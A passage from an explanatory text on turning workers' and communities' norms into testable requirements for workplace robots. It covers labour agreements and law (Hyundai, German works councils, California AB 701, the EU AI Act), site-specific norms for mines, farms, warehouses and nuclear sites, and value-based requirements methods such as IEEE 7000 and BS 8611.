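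Pay talks at Hyundai opened on 6 May, and the union's demands included guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a demand for a veto over the robots. In June, more than 86% of the roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike. From 13 to 15 July, the day and night shifts each stopped work for two hours a day. *Hyundai Motor begins three-day strike after wage talks fail* (The Straits Times) reports that a Hyundai executive vice-president expressed "deep regret" and said the company needed its new models to restore earnings.

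The Hyundai Motor union's demands went beyond robots to include a larger bonus, a later retirement age and the return of dismissed members. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) attributes the strikes to those three issues. The Wall Street Journal therefore gives the robots too much weight when it describes the walkout as the first in the world's car industry aimed specifically at humanoid robots, a description cited in Money.bg's Bulgarian report *За първи път в историята*. Stoppages continued into August and ended with a full-day strike on the 21st, the union's first in ten years. By then the union had struck for 60 hours, which cut production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles.

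Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. On job security and AI, the two sides promised to hold talks about employment whenever Hyundai launches new lines of business. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports this from a copy of the deal that Reuters saw. Hyundai's summary, in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), adds that they will "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes" and respond jointly to changes in the industry. According to the summary, both sides regard physical AI and robotics as essential to the company's survival. The reported terms include no veto, no cap on the number of robots and no guarantee for existing jobs. Hyundai did promise to hire 500 production workers in Korea, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028,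 according to The Investor.

Hyundai Motor union members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55% of the votes cast. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, reports 19,183 votes in favour among 39,638 members, so slightly less than half of the membership supported it. The vote is weak evidence of what members think about robots because the package was mostly about pay.

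The union demanded consent in January but accepted information and discussion in August. The January demand is therefore not the agreed norm, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the deal that the workers no longer cared. Three weeks after the result, Hyundai opened a training centre for Atlas in Georgia, where the company faces no union resistance, according to The Korea Herald. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) puts the planned fleet at about 25,000 robots worldwide.

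### Co-determination in Germany

In Germany, workers have a legal right to some of what the Hyundai union had to bargain for. Employees at a site can elect a works council, which is separate from any union. The council has a right of co-determination on certain subjects, meaning that the employer needs its agreement before acting. These subjects include introducing technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

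The courts read this broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), the Federal Labour Court requires only that a device be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. The parts robot clearly qualifies, because its cameras can identify people and its delivery log could show how quickly each worker empties a shelf. IOE's *Germany labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring* describes a company that collected images of its employees to check that they kept a safe distance, and had the files anonymised abroad. The court still found a breach of co-determination.

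If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair, and its decision replaces the missing agreement. A works council can therefore delay the cameras and shape their use, but it has no absolute veto. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that if an employer goes ahead without the council, the council can ask a labour court to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use. The council can also call in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

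For the parts robot, a works agreement could lead to this requirement: "The robot shall store delivery times only as hourly totals for groups of at least six benches, and shall keep no record of an individual's speed." A tester can check this by opening the log. The one-year record of safety-related decisions could still identify workers, because the time and place of a protective stop may show who stepped in front of the robot. The agreement should therefore restrict who can read that record, for instance by requiring one password from management and another from the works council.

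Works councils also have a say in bonus rates, unless a collective agreement sets them. The council could use this to push for a bonus formula that adjusts for the late deliveries the distance limit causes at crowded benches. That might work better than asking for a different route, since any other route past people would be just as slow.

Co-determination is much weaker on jobs. If the robot brings a major change to the operation, the employer has to negotiate with the works council over whether and how to carry it out, but Covington notes that the council cannot force an agreement. It can only force a social plan, which deals with the consequences for employees and typically includes severance pay. The council's rights may also shrink, because the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI.

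BMW is testing a humanoid robot on wheels in Leipzig (Torka, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*). According to stol.it's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion*, the plant's manager said that nobody need fear losing their job because of the robots and that employees would move to other tasks. Her promise concerns what BMW does with its staff, so whether BMW keeps it does not depend on the robots' software.

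### A quota law in California

Many US warehouse workers have no works council or union, and some states have passed laws on their pace of work instead. Under California's AB 701, in force since 2022, employers at large warehouses must tell each worker in writing which quota applies and what can happen if they miss it. No quota may prevent workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. A worker who believes a quota does so can request a copy of it and 90 days of their own speed data.

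The law does not cover a factory hall, but the parts robot could do similar work in a warehouse. Suppose it brings goods to one packer every two and a half minutes, which makes 192 deliveries in eight working hours. Two ten-minute rest breaks and two eight-minute walks to the toilet and back take 36 minutes, which leaves time for only 177. The requirement could read: "The robot shall bring no more than 177 deliveries to one worker in an eight-hour shift, and shall wait whenever the worker presses the pause button, without recording who pressed it." The last clause keeps the robot from creating a new problem by logging every toilet visit to prove that it allowed them.

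A robot that keeps no individual records can satisfy both AB 701 and the German requirement. AB 701 gives workers a right to speed data that a works agreement might prohibit, but it does not require employers to collect that data or to provide data they do not have. Without these records, though, a worker who thinks the pace is too fast has less evidence.

A robot can set the pace of work even if nobody has written down a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas. An employer whose robot sets the pace could make the same argument, so it would be safer to treat the robot's delivery rate as a quota and publish it.

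### An automation clause in the ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States have won more control over machines than Hyundai's workers did. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has a contract with port employers until September 2030 that bans fully automated equipment, meaning equipment that works without human interaction. Employers must negotiate staffing and workforce protections before they introduce semi-automated equipment. Geography probably helps explain the union's stronger position, because a carmaker can try out robots at a plant abroad, but cargo for New York has to land nearby.

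Under a clause like this, the factory could not use the parts robot as designed. It might be able to keep the robot by adding a requirement such as "The robot shall start each delivery round only after a worker has released it at the terminal." This requirement is easy to test, but the parties would have to settle how much human interaction is enough, because one worker pressing a button for twenty robots would satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose. The staffing terms bind only the employer. The robot can check that someone has logged in, but not whether the company hired as many people as it promised.

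### The AI Act's employment rules

The AI Act treats some workplace software as high-risk because of how employers use it. This includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than first planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Because these duties depend on how the software is used, the Omnibus's separate treatment of AI in machinery should not remove them.

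The robot's delivery software probably does not fall under these rules if it only looks for the shortest route. It probably does if it allocates work by individual behaviour, for example by learning that the worker at bench 7 empties the shelf quickly and sending more parts there. The employer would then have to inform the workers and their representatives before using the software, assign its oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, and keep its logs for at least six months. One resulting requirement would be: "The supervisor on duty shall be able to change or cancel any delivery assignment, and the robot shall carry out the change on its next trip."

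A simpler option is to keep the software out of the category with a different requirement: "The delivery software shall use no data about an individual's behaviour or traits." This also fits the works agreement, but without such data the software cannot give a tired worker a slower pace.

The rules also exempt some older designs. According to Cuatrecasas, a supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without the new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A factory could therefore buy the robot's software in 2028 without these protections. In Germany, the works council could ask for equivalent terms in the works agreement.

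### Norms for the machine and norms for its owner

To separate the norms for the robot from those for the employer who owns it, an engineer can ask whether a tester could find a breach by examining the robot alone. If not, the norm binds the employer, at least in part. The right-hand column marks the norms that nobody can code into the robot.

| Expectation | What engineers can build into the robot | What binds only the employer |
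|---|---|---|
| Consent to deployment | A lock that opens only with a code from the workers' representatives | Seeking agreement before ordering the robot |
| Job security | Nothing | Dismissing nobody because of the robot |
| Bearable pace | A limit on deliveries and a pause button | Penalising nobody for using the button |
| Limits on monitoring | No record of an individual's speed | Not collecting the same data by other means |
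| A say in changes | Refusal of any update that lacks a second signature | Explaining the update in time for objections to matter |
| Someone answerable for harm | A record of each stop and of the supervisor on duty | Accepting responsibility and paying compensation |

The lock and the second signature can show that a representative entered a code, but not that the employer gave honest information or that the representative felt free to refuse. They are still worth having because they make it harder for a manager to skip the conversation.

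Several features in the middle column depend on the employer's norms in the right-hand column, which engineers may be tempted to drop because they cannot test them on the robot. If a team leader asks everyone who pauses the robot to explain themselves, workers will stop pressing the button, and the robot will still pass every test. The employer's norms therefore need to be written into the works agreement or the labour contract, with a named manager responsible for each.

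## How the norms change with the industry, the site and the culture

Nearly everyone who works close to an autonomous machine expects somebody to be able to stop it, but how they stop it depends on the site. A Western Australian mine has procedures for shutting down all the trucks in an area. In a Californian field where people are picking, an operator sits at the tractor's controls. A warehouse robot may have a red button within a worker's reach, while a robot in a radioactive cell has an operator who watches it from another room. An engineer who copied the requirement from one site to another would get it wrong. For example, a red button on a haul truck is little help if a worker has to walk up to the moving truck to press it.

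### Four questions to ask of any setting

Four questions bring out most of these differences:

1. Who is exposed to the machine, and has anyone trained them?
2. Who may override it?
3. Who customarily has the right of way?
4. Is it safe for the machine to stand still?

People's training determines how much the machine can leave to them. A trained worker knows that a stopped truck may start again, but a visitor may not know this, so a machine among visitors has to give more warning. Whoever overrides the machine has to understand it and be able to see what is happening, and the person standing nearest does not always meet both conditions. People follow right-of-way rules out of habit, so even a slow machine can surprise them if it breaks those rules.

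The fourth question is easy to overlook because engineers often treat stopping as the natural response to trouble. It is the right response for some machines, such as the robot in *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which turns the hazards of a robot that helps people dress into formal requirements. The robot must stop at once if it loses track of the user. But ships and trains can't always stop safely, and on a public road stopping can do harm. In December 2025, several Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the middle of San Francisco's streets after a power cut put out the traffic lights (Engadget, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). From July 2028, California will penalise companies whose robotaxis block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The state's new road rules also require companies to direct their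 vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

### Driverless trucks in Western Australian mines

Mines control who gets near autonomous machines. Under the code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), a mine should keep its driverless trucks, loaders and drills in an "autonomous area" with controlled entry points. It should separate them from crewed vehicles where possible and consider building separate roads for light vehicles. Everyone on the site should receive awareness training, including people who never enter the area. Most of these provisions are recommendations, but a court can use the code as evidence of what a mine could reasonably have done.

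The code also advises caution about overrides. A mine may restrict some functions to authorised staff, and its emergency procedures should allow it to isolate all or part of the area and shut the equipment down. Someone from the autonomous mining team should brief rescuers before they enter and may have to escort them. The code lists overriding an alarm as a human error that could send a truck somewhere it shouldn't be, so giving more people an override would not necessarily make the mine safer.

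Each mine decides right of way and should have traffic rules for encounters between driverless vehicles, crewed vehicles and pedestrians. The state's newer traffic code, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), likewise guides each mine to develop its own traffic management plan. A truck moved from one mine to another may therefore need new priority rules, although the law and the language stay the same.

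Such rules are not enough if the other driver can't tell what the truck will do, as an accident before the 2015 code shows. A driverless truck and a water cart collided, and the cart's driver received minor injuries. PACE Today reports that the cart had a system for monitoring the trucks' paths, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do. The mine had also poorly managed changes to the roads in its control system. The cart would have met a requirement that every crewed vehicle carry a display. A better requirement might be: "The truck shall not enter a shared junction until the driver of any crewed vehicle approaching it has acknowledged the truck's route."

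The code defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, whether the machine is running or shut down. But its guidance on reporting incidents treats unwanted movement as much more serious than unwanted stopping. A mine has to report a truck that fails to stop on command or starts without the all-clear, but not one that fails to start. The code also lists the risks of somebody walking up to a truck that has broken down, or restarting it remotely without a proper view of its surroundings.

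### Driverless tractors in California

California addresses the same norm through the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, which requires an operator at the controls of all self-propelled farm equipment when it moves under its own power. Machines that follow a furrow are excepted if they go no faster than 2 miles per hour (3.2 kilometres per hour) and an operator stays within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, with a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby. The exception therefore doesn't cover a driverless tractor supervised from a distant office.

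According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, has clarified that the rule allows driverless tractors when no workers are in the zone of danger. A robot could then work alone in a vineyard at night but need an operator in the morning, when the pickers arrive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six light robots that treat vines with ultraviolet lamps after dark. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks the clarification covers such night work, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this, and for now a person in the field controls the robots.

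The state's standards board has rejected two petitions to change the rule, one from 2019 and one that the tractor maker Monarch filed in 2021. An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and academics then met three times, and the agency's staff proposed four options:

- allow only light, low-powered and slow machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
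- approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now.

The board had not begun formal rulemaking by the end of August 2026, and in September AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) still called the matter "unfinished business".

Growers argue that the rule prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to change it. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, which nobody can collect under the existing law. He is partly right. The committee found almost no injury data on driverless tractors anywhere, but a company can apply for a temporary exemption to run a trial, as Monarch did. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports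 that when the board turned down Monarch's petition, several members complained that the trial had not involved farmworker unions or labour groups. A trial that workers had helped to design might have produced data that both sides accepted.

The state adopted the rule in the 1970s to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors. A tractor with nobody aboard cannot crush its driver, so removing the driver prevents these injuries more effectively than the rule does. However, the furrow exception shows that the operator must also watch for other workers. A driverless tractor can replace the operator in this role only if it detects people at least as reliably as an attentive driver. The outcome of the dispute should therefore depend on how well the tractor detects a picker crouching behind a vine.

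Norms that differ between industries do not always reflect different risks. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau notes that the ban covers only agriculture, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Most people who walk through parks have had no training. In Australia, by contrast, farmers have borrowed from mining. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) acknowledges the Western Australian mining code and had the support of that state's mining regulator. An engineer who finds a strict rule in one industry and none in another should check how old the rule is before assuming that anyone compared the risks.

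### Warehouses

A warehouse lacks the controlled entrances of a mine, and people are still there at night, when a field would be empty. Permanent staff may have been trained on the robots, but agency workers might be on their first day, and lorry drivers from other companies come and go. The robots therefore have to be safe for the least prepared person who can reach them.

California leaves much of the rest to the employer. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Rules* requires every employer that uses industrial trucks to post and enforce a set of operating rules. Forklift drivers can read a posted rule about giving way at a crossing, but the employer must also have that rule programmed into any robot that uses the crossing. If the employer updates only the poster or only the software, a driver and a robot may both proceed as if they had priority.

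A sensible rule is to let anyone nearby stop the robot but only a trained person restart it, because a careless restart can injure the person who pressed the button, while a needless stop delays work by only a few minutes. Standing still is usually safe in a warehouse, but the exceptions depend on the building. A robot that stops in front of a fire door or around a blind corner in a forklift lane creates a hazard, so the site has to mark such places on the robot's map.

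### Nuclear sites

On a nuclear site, radiation keeps most people away from the machine. Those who go in wear protective suits, some supplied with air through a hose. The roboticist Barry Lennox says in Uncrewed Systems Technology that AI in contaminated areas usually does only simple tasks, such as avoiding obstacles so that operators need not worry about hitting a wall. He expects human operators to remain central as the technology improves. Researchers are also testing more independent machines. The University of York describes a robot arm that a team trained with AI to work by itself in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material.

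An operator who cannot see the robot directly can use an override well only if they understand what the robot is doing. Nuclear sites therefore need requirements for explanations. In a 2022 paper cited by *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), Hazel Taylor and colleagues considered whether AI systems in nuclear facilities should explain decisions the way humans do. Their 2025 case study covers eliciting requirements for explanations. An operator busy with the robot has little time to read, so a requirement for a pipe-inspection robot might be: "The robot shall give its reason for any change of route in one sentence, and shall show more detail only on request."

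It is less settled how to find out what operators need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, finds no standard practice for this. It cites research in which interviews proved more efficient than focus groups or surveys, but which did not include watching people at work. Interviews are a reasonable place to start, but operators may not mention what they do out of habit.

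The question about standing still is the hardest of the four here. A robot that stops in a contaminated room harms nobody at first, but a person may have to go in and fetch it. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), which reports on an exercise with the German nuclear emergency service KHG, found that users' main priority was robots that run reliably on request and around the clock. The robot could be required to keep enough charge to leave the room, and to leave if it loses contact with its operator. Leaving on its own would require more independence than operators usually allow, when they are least able to supervise it.

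### The settings side by side

The mining and farming answers come mainly from the rules above. Those for warehouses and nuclear sites are partly judgements about good practice.

| Setting | Who is exposed | Who may override | Right of way | Is standing still safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, Western Australia | Workers with awareness training, behind controlled entrances | Control room and authorised staff | The mine's own traffic rules | Usually, until someone approaches or restarts the truck |
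| Farm, California | Field workers, perhaps with no training on the machine | Operator at the controls, unless the field is empty | Everyone must be clear before the machine starts | Usually |
| Warehouse | Trained staff, new agency workers, visiting drivers | Anyone can stop it, a trained person restarts it | The employer's posted rules | Usually, but not at fire doors or blind corners |
| Nuclear site | Trained operators at a distance, recovery crews | Remote operator | Rarely matters, because people and robot seldom meet | Not if someone has to go in to recover the robot |

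The parts robot's hall is most like the warehouse. Assembly workers are there every day and can learn how the robot behaves, but the lorry driver who crosses the hall for a signature cannot. If the company used the robot in a locked storage hall at night, the first answer would change and the robot could drive at full speed much more of the time.

### Which norms people name for different places

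*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on what ordinary people, rather than the authorities behind rules and codes, expect in a setting. The first used pictures of eight places, including a library, a restaurant, a boardroom and a harvest. Each of the 80 participants, recruited online, saw four of the places. For each picture, one group had up to a minute to type what one is "supposed to do here", and the other group typed what one is "not allowed to do here" under the same time limit. The researchers then compared the ten most common answers for each place.

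Prohibitions overlapped between places much more than prescriptions, the things one is supposed to do. Only 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%) appeared for just one place, compared with 70 of the 80 prescriptions (87.5%).

These figures probably exaggerate the differences, because people may not think of a norm they would accept if somebody suggested it. The second experiment tested this with 100 people, who saw a place and answered yes or no to 14 actions. Half the actions came from the earlier answers for that place and half from those for other places. More than 90% recognised the prescriptions for that place, and about half also accepted the ones from elsewhere. The gap was small for prohibitions, with roughly 80% accepting those for that place and 70% accepting those from elsewhere.

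Both experiments suggest that prohibitions carry over to new settings better than prescriptions do. When the parts robot moves to a new site, its engineers can use the old list of prohibitions as a first draft, but they should ask the new workers from scratch what the robot ought to do. This advice goes beyond the results, since the participants judged how people should behave in everyday scenes. Malle and colleagues regard such answers as a starting point, to be supplemented with manuals, training materials and interviews.

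Norms for people may also not apply to machines at all. *A/IS culture and context*, a page of extracts from the guide *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineering association IEEE, gives the example that people expect a robot worker, but not a human one, to work without regular breaks. A survey for the parts robot should therefore ask "What should the robot do here?" rather than "What should one do here?"

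### Which differences are large enough to change a requirement

Sites with different norms can sometimes share the same requirement. Suppose that workers in one country are comfortable when a robot passes 1 metre away, while those in another prefer 1.5 metres. With the braking figures used earlier for the parts robot, the safety distance in metres at a speed of v metres per second is 1.32 + v + 0.25v². This exceeds 1.5 metres at speeds above about 0.17 metres per second, so the cultural difference hardly affects a moving robot. It matters when the robot has stopped and is waiting beside someone, so each site should be able to set the waiting distance, while the driving distance can stay the same everywhere.

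For other numerical differences, the manufacturer could use the strictest value at all sites. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it hampers the other sites. An extra half-metre of waiting distance makes almost no difference in most halls, but driving at half speed everywhere because one site has many visitors would reduce deliveries at the other sites by a third.

No such compromise is possible when a convention has only two versions. People keep left in some countries and right in others, and a robot that drives down the middle suits neither group. The same is true of priority at a crossing, where either the forklift or the robot goes first. The requirement has to change for even a small difference of this kind.

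The norms also change with the languages workers speak. California requires training for workers who ride on tractor-mounted carriers to be in languages they all understand. A spoken warning from the parts robot also needs to be in languages that all the workers understand. In a hall where workers speak five languages, a light or a simple sound may work better.

People at the same site can also differ in what they need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* cites a study of farming in which how much detail people needed in explanations depended on their age, their experience of technology and their confidence in using it. A single setting for each country would not account for these differences, so the robot should let each user ask for more or less detail. The same word can also need different numbers in different situations, even for one robot. In the requirements for the dressing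 robot, Chakraborty and colleagues translated "timely" as five time steps in one case and 30 seconds in another, on the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments.

### One global rule set or local adjustment

A manufacturer has good reasons to want one set of rules for every site. It can test a robot once and use the evidence everywhere, and technicians who travel between sites know what the robot will do. A single set also protects workers with little bargaining power, because a local manager can't relax it to meet a deadline.

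But one set of norms cannot include everything. *A/IS culture and context* argues that a universal set for all machines is unrealistic, and that tailoring a machine completely to individual preferences is inadvisable. It recommends that designers identify the norms of the community where the machine will work, for the task it will do, and build in none that violate universal human rights. The examples above support this, since traffic plans differ between mines and no global rule could determine who goes first when a truck reaches a junction.

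A local custom may be unjust. Suppose the permanent staff in one hall have always received their parts before the agency workers. If 80% of the workers are permanent, a survey could easily find enough support for this custom to count it as a norm, and a robot that learned from the hall's past deliveries would reproduce it. Methods like those of Malle and colleagues measure what a community expects and how widely the expectation is shared, but they cannot establish whether it is fair.

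*A/IS culture and context* says designers should represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. It says local laws and norms will prevail in most conflicts, but that a community may have to be persuaded to let a machine follow international law or humanitarian principles rather than racist or sexist practices. It doesn't say who should do the persuading, beyond suggesting that democratic processes may be needed. A manufacturer could also abuse this exception by dismissing any inconvenient custom as backward. A useful test is to ask who bears the burden of a custom and whether they had a say in it. The agency workers bear the whole burden of waiting and probably had no say. A custom of letting the forklift go first passes the test easily because it delays everyone by only a few seconds.

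For the parts robot, the manufacturer could fix some rules for all sites and leave others open within limits:

| Fixed everywhere | Set by each site |
|---|---|
| Safety distances and force limits, at least as strict as the law requires | Waiting distance, above a fixed minimum |
| Anyone can stop the robot | Who is trained to restart it |
| No delivery priority based on a worker's sex, origin or type of contract | Priority for urgent jobs |
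| A warning before every turn | Its language, sound or light |
| No parking at emergency exits | Which side to drive on and who goes first at crossings |

A tester can check the ban on unfair priorities by trying to enter one. A manager could still get round the ban by marking the benches where permanent staff sit as "urgent". But if the agency workers sit together, their representatives can compare the agency workers' waiting times with everyone else's each month, using the group totals that the works agreement allows.

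## Deriving requirements from principles with the people affected

Many norms are too vague to test, even when an engineer knows which ones apply at a site. For example, the parts robot's programmers can't implement "respect the workers' privacy" as written. Several published methods for deriving requirements from such principles differ in who takes part and how close they get to a testable requirement. Researchers have tried them mostly on care robots, medical devices and consumer software, so using them in a factory extends them to a setting where they have been tried less.

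### From a value down to a requirement

The simplest method is Van de Poel's values hierarchy, which translates values into norms and norms into design requirements. For the parts robot, it translated privacy at work into a requirement to blur faces and delete images within 24 hours.

Reading the hierarchy upwards, from a requirement to its norm, helps to check whether the requirement is an appropriate response to the norm and whether it is enough. Blurring and deletion are appropriate but not enough. A shift manager could watch the robot's live pictures all day without storing any, so the robot also needs a requirement for live pictures.

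Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value, which means clarifying what it is, from specifying it, which means turning it into norms and requirements for a particular setting. A lawyer or philosopher can do the first without seeing the site, but the second takes people who know the setting. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming technology project IoF2020, describes the step from values to requirements as translation rather than deduction. In its example, autonomy becomes requirements to show users their options, with the pros and cons of each. Another team could derive a different requirement from autonomy, such as a pause button.

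The hierarchy therefore records a judgement without justifying it. It also does not show how to find the values or whether the machine can meet the requirements.

### Finding the values and ranking them

IEEE 7000 is a standard for the whole path from collecting values to designing the technology. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it in 2022. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) lists five processes:

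| Process | What the team does | Possible result for the parts robot |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Describes how and where the system will work and whom it affects | A list of everyone who crosses the hall in a week |
| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Collects values from stakeholders, groups them and ranks them | Safety, privacy and fairness between benches, in that order |
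| Ethical requirements definition | Turns each value into a requirement, with a threshold where possible | Nobody at the supervisor's terminal can recognise a worker |
| Ethical risk-based design | Looks for threats to each requirement and adds controls | The face detector may miss a worker in goggles, so the software masks the whole body |
| Transparency management | Tells stakeholders how it dealt with their concerns | A list of decisions on the canteen noticeboard |

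Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), who both worked on the standard, explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and system design, guides the team but is not solely responsible for the ethics. To collect values, the team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each based on a moral theory. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if people used it at scale. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which of their own principles participants think are at stake and want society to keep. For the parts robot, participants answering the virtue ethics question might worry that workers who always wait for the next delivery will stop planning their own work. Teams can add a question from a local philosophical or spiritual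 tradition.

Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting with a ready-made list of values. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a fashion retailer's system for tracking older customers inside a shop. One group had read a list that included privacy and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that getting help from staff mattered most. The comparison supports visiting the site, but it cannot show that the list caused the difference, because only one group is said to have made the visit. Their method also uses law and philosophy to complete the values that stakeholders name. Lists can likewise reveal values that nobody in the room mentioned, so it makes sense to consult one after asking people.

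Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the values. The criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and what existing laws and guidelines require. In the shop, data protection law would move privacy back up the ranking even if customers cared more about help.

The quality of the ranking depends on the choice of representatives. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable. His stakeholders also include people who never use a technology but are affected by it, such as the cleaners and visiting lorry drivers in the parts robot's hall. A friendly worker picked by the shift manager does not represent them. It would be better for each group, including the agency workers, to choose its own representative, and for the representatives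 to report back before the group agrees to anything. They also need paid time for this.

The team records the results in a "Value Register", a numbered chain from each value to the technical controls that protect it. Some requirements in the register are organisational. For example, the shop's tracking app could have a large help button, but the shop would also have to employ enough staff to respond. An auditor could use the register to see why the parts robot masks bodies, or why the company rejected a feature. Following the standard is voluntary and does not amount to compliance with the law.

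### Ethical hazards in the risk assessment

A factory that finds IEEE 7000 too demanding can instead extend the risk assessment it already has to carry out, using BS 8611, a guide from the British standards body BSI that treats ethical problems as hazards. In the current edition (BSI, 2023), ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* explains that physical hazards are included because most of them can also cause fear and stress.

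The contents of the earlier edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), list the work in order: ethical risk assessment, guidelines and protective measures, design recommendations, verification, and information for users. For the parts robot, the assessment could list a worker's fear when the robot approaches from behind as a psychological hazard. A sound when the robot comes within 5 metres might reduce that fear. The assessment could also list a social hazard, the loss of contact with the storeroom colleagues who used to bring the parts. To limit that loss, a person might still make one delivery round a day.

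Safety engineers will find this approach familiar, which is a practical advantage. But it starts from harm, so it is less likely to bring out what people would like the robot to do. BSI names designers, managers, operators and systems integrators, among others, as readers, so a factory has to invite the assembly workers deliberately. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* also cautions that the proposed measures may not be sufficient in every scenario.

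### Proxies and capabilities

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, pay closer attention to what the machine can sense and do. Between the principle and the rule they put a proxy, an observable stand-in for the principle. Asking for assent, for example, can stand in for respecting autonomy. Each proxy then has to match a capability, such as voice recognition, because a robot that cannot recognise an answer cannot follow a rule about assent. The method has five stages:

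1. Choose the principles that matter for this machine in this setting.
2. Find proxies for the principles, match them to the machine's capabilities and write preliminary rules.
3. Ask which other norms each rule could harm.
4. Identify conflicts and, where possible, resolve them by adding exceptions.
5. Record how the rule affects each principle, and check the new version for new problems.

The participants can include users, carers, developers, lawyers, ethicists, community leaders and members of the public. Roboticists explain the system's capabilities to the others, who then consider how each one could affect a principle. For example, a motion sensor that uses infrared raises fewer privacy concerns than one that uses a camera.

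Townsend and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that helps people dress. A preliminary rule, based on autonomy, has the robot open the curtains when the user tells it to. This could expose the user to passers-by, so the group adds an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal might upset the user badly, so they add a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. This second exception is debatable, since a distressed person may later regret having been seen. Under the method, the stakeholders decide whether to keep it, and they stop revising the rule when further changes would no longer make them more confident in it.

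A proxy can also fail to match the principle behind it. Another of the dressing robot's rules is to close the curtains before dressing someone, except on the third floor or above. The floor number stands in for whether anyone can see in, and it fails if there is a tall building across the street. Calinescu and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which their home-care robot was to call for help if it found the user on the floor, unless the user did not assent. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot would not have called for help when it was most needed. The researchers corrected the rule so that a lack of assent counts only if the user is responsive.

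The group can find both errors more easily by looking for situations where the robot satisfies the proxy but still violates the principle, and situations where it fails the proxy although nobody's interests suffer.

### When a value conflicts with the machine's design

Rules like these do not record how a value relates to the machine's ordinary job. To address this, *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) models values as goals, alongside goals for the system's functions and for how it adapts to change. Software translates all the goals into rules and checks the rules for conflicts, which the stakeholders then negotiate.

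Silva Junior and colleagues tested the method on one system, a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. The software found a conflict that arises when a patient reduces their consent from full to partial tracking while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent requires the system to stop, but its monitoring goal requires it to continue.

In a negotiation with two requirements engineering experts, the system's engineer said that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

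The rules no longer conflict, but this may not respect the patient, who withdrew consent and is still being tracked. No patient took part in the session, so nobody could say whether anonymous tracking was acceptable. The group also treated the sensors as fixed, when it could have concluded that the system lacked sensors that a patient can switch off safely.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who takes part | What it produces | Where it stops |
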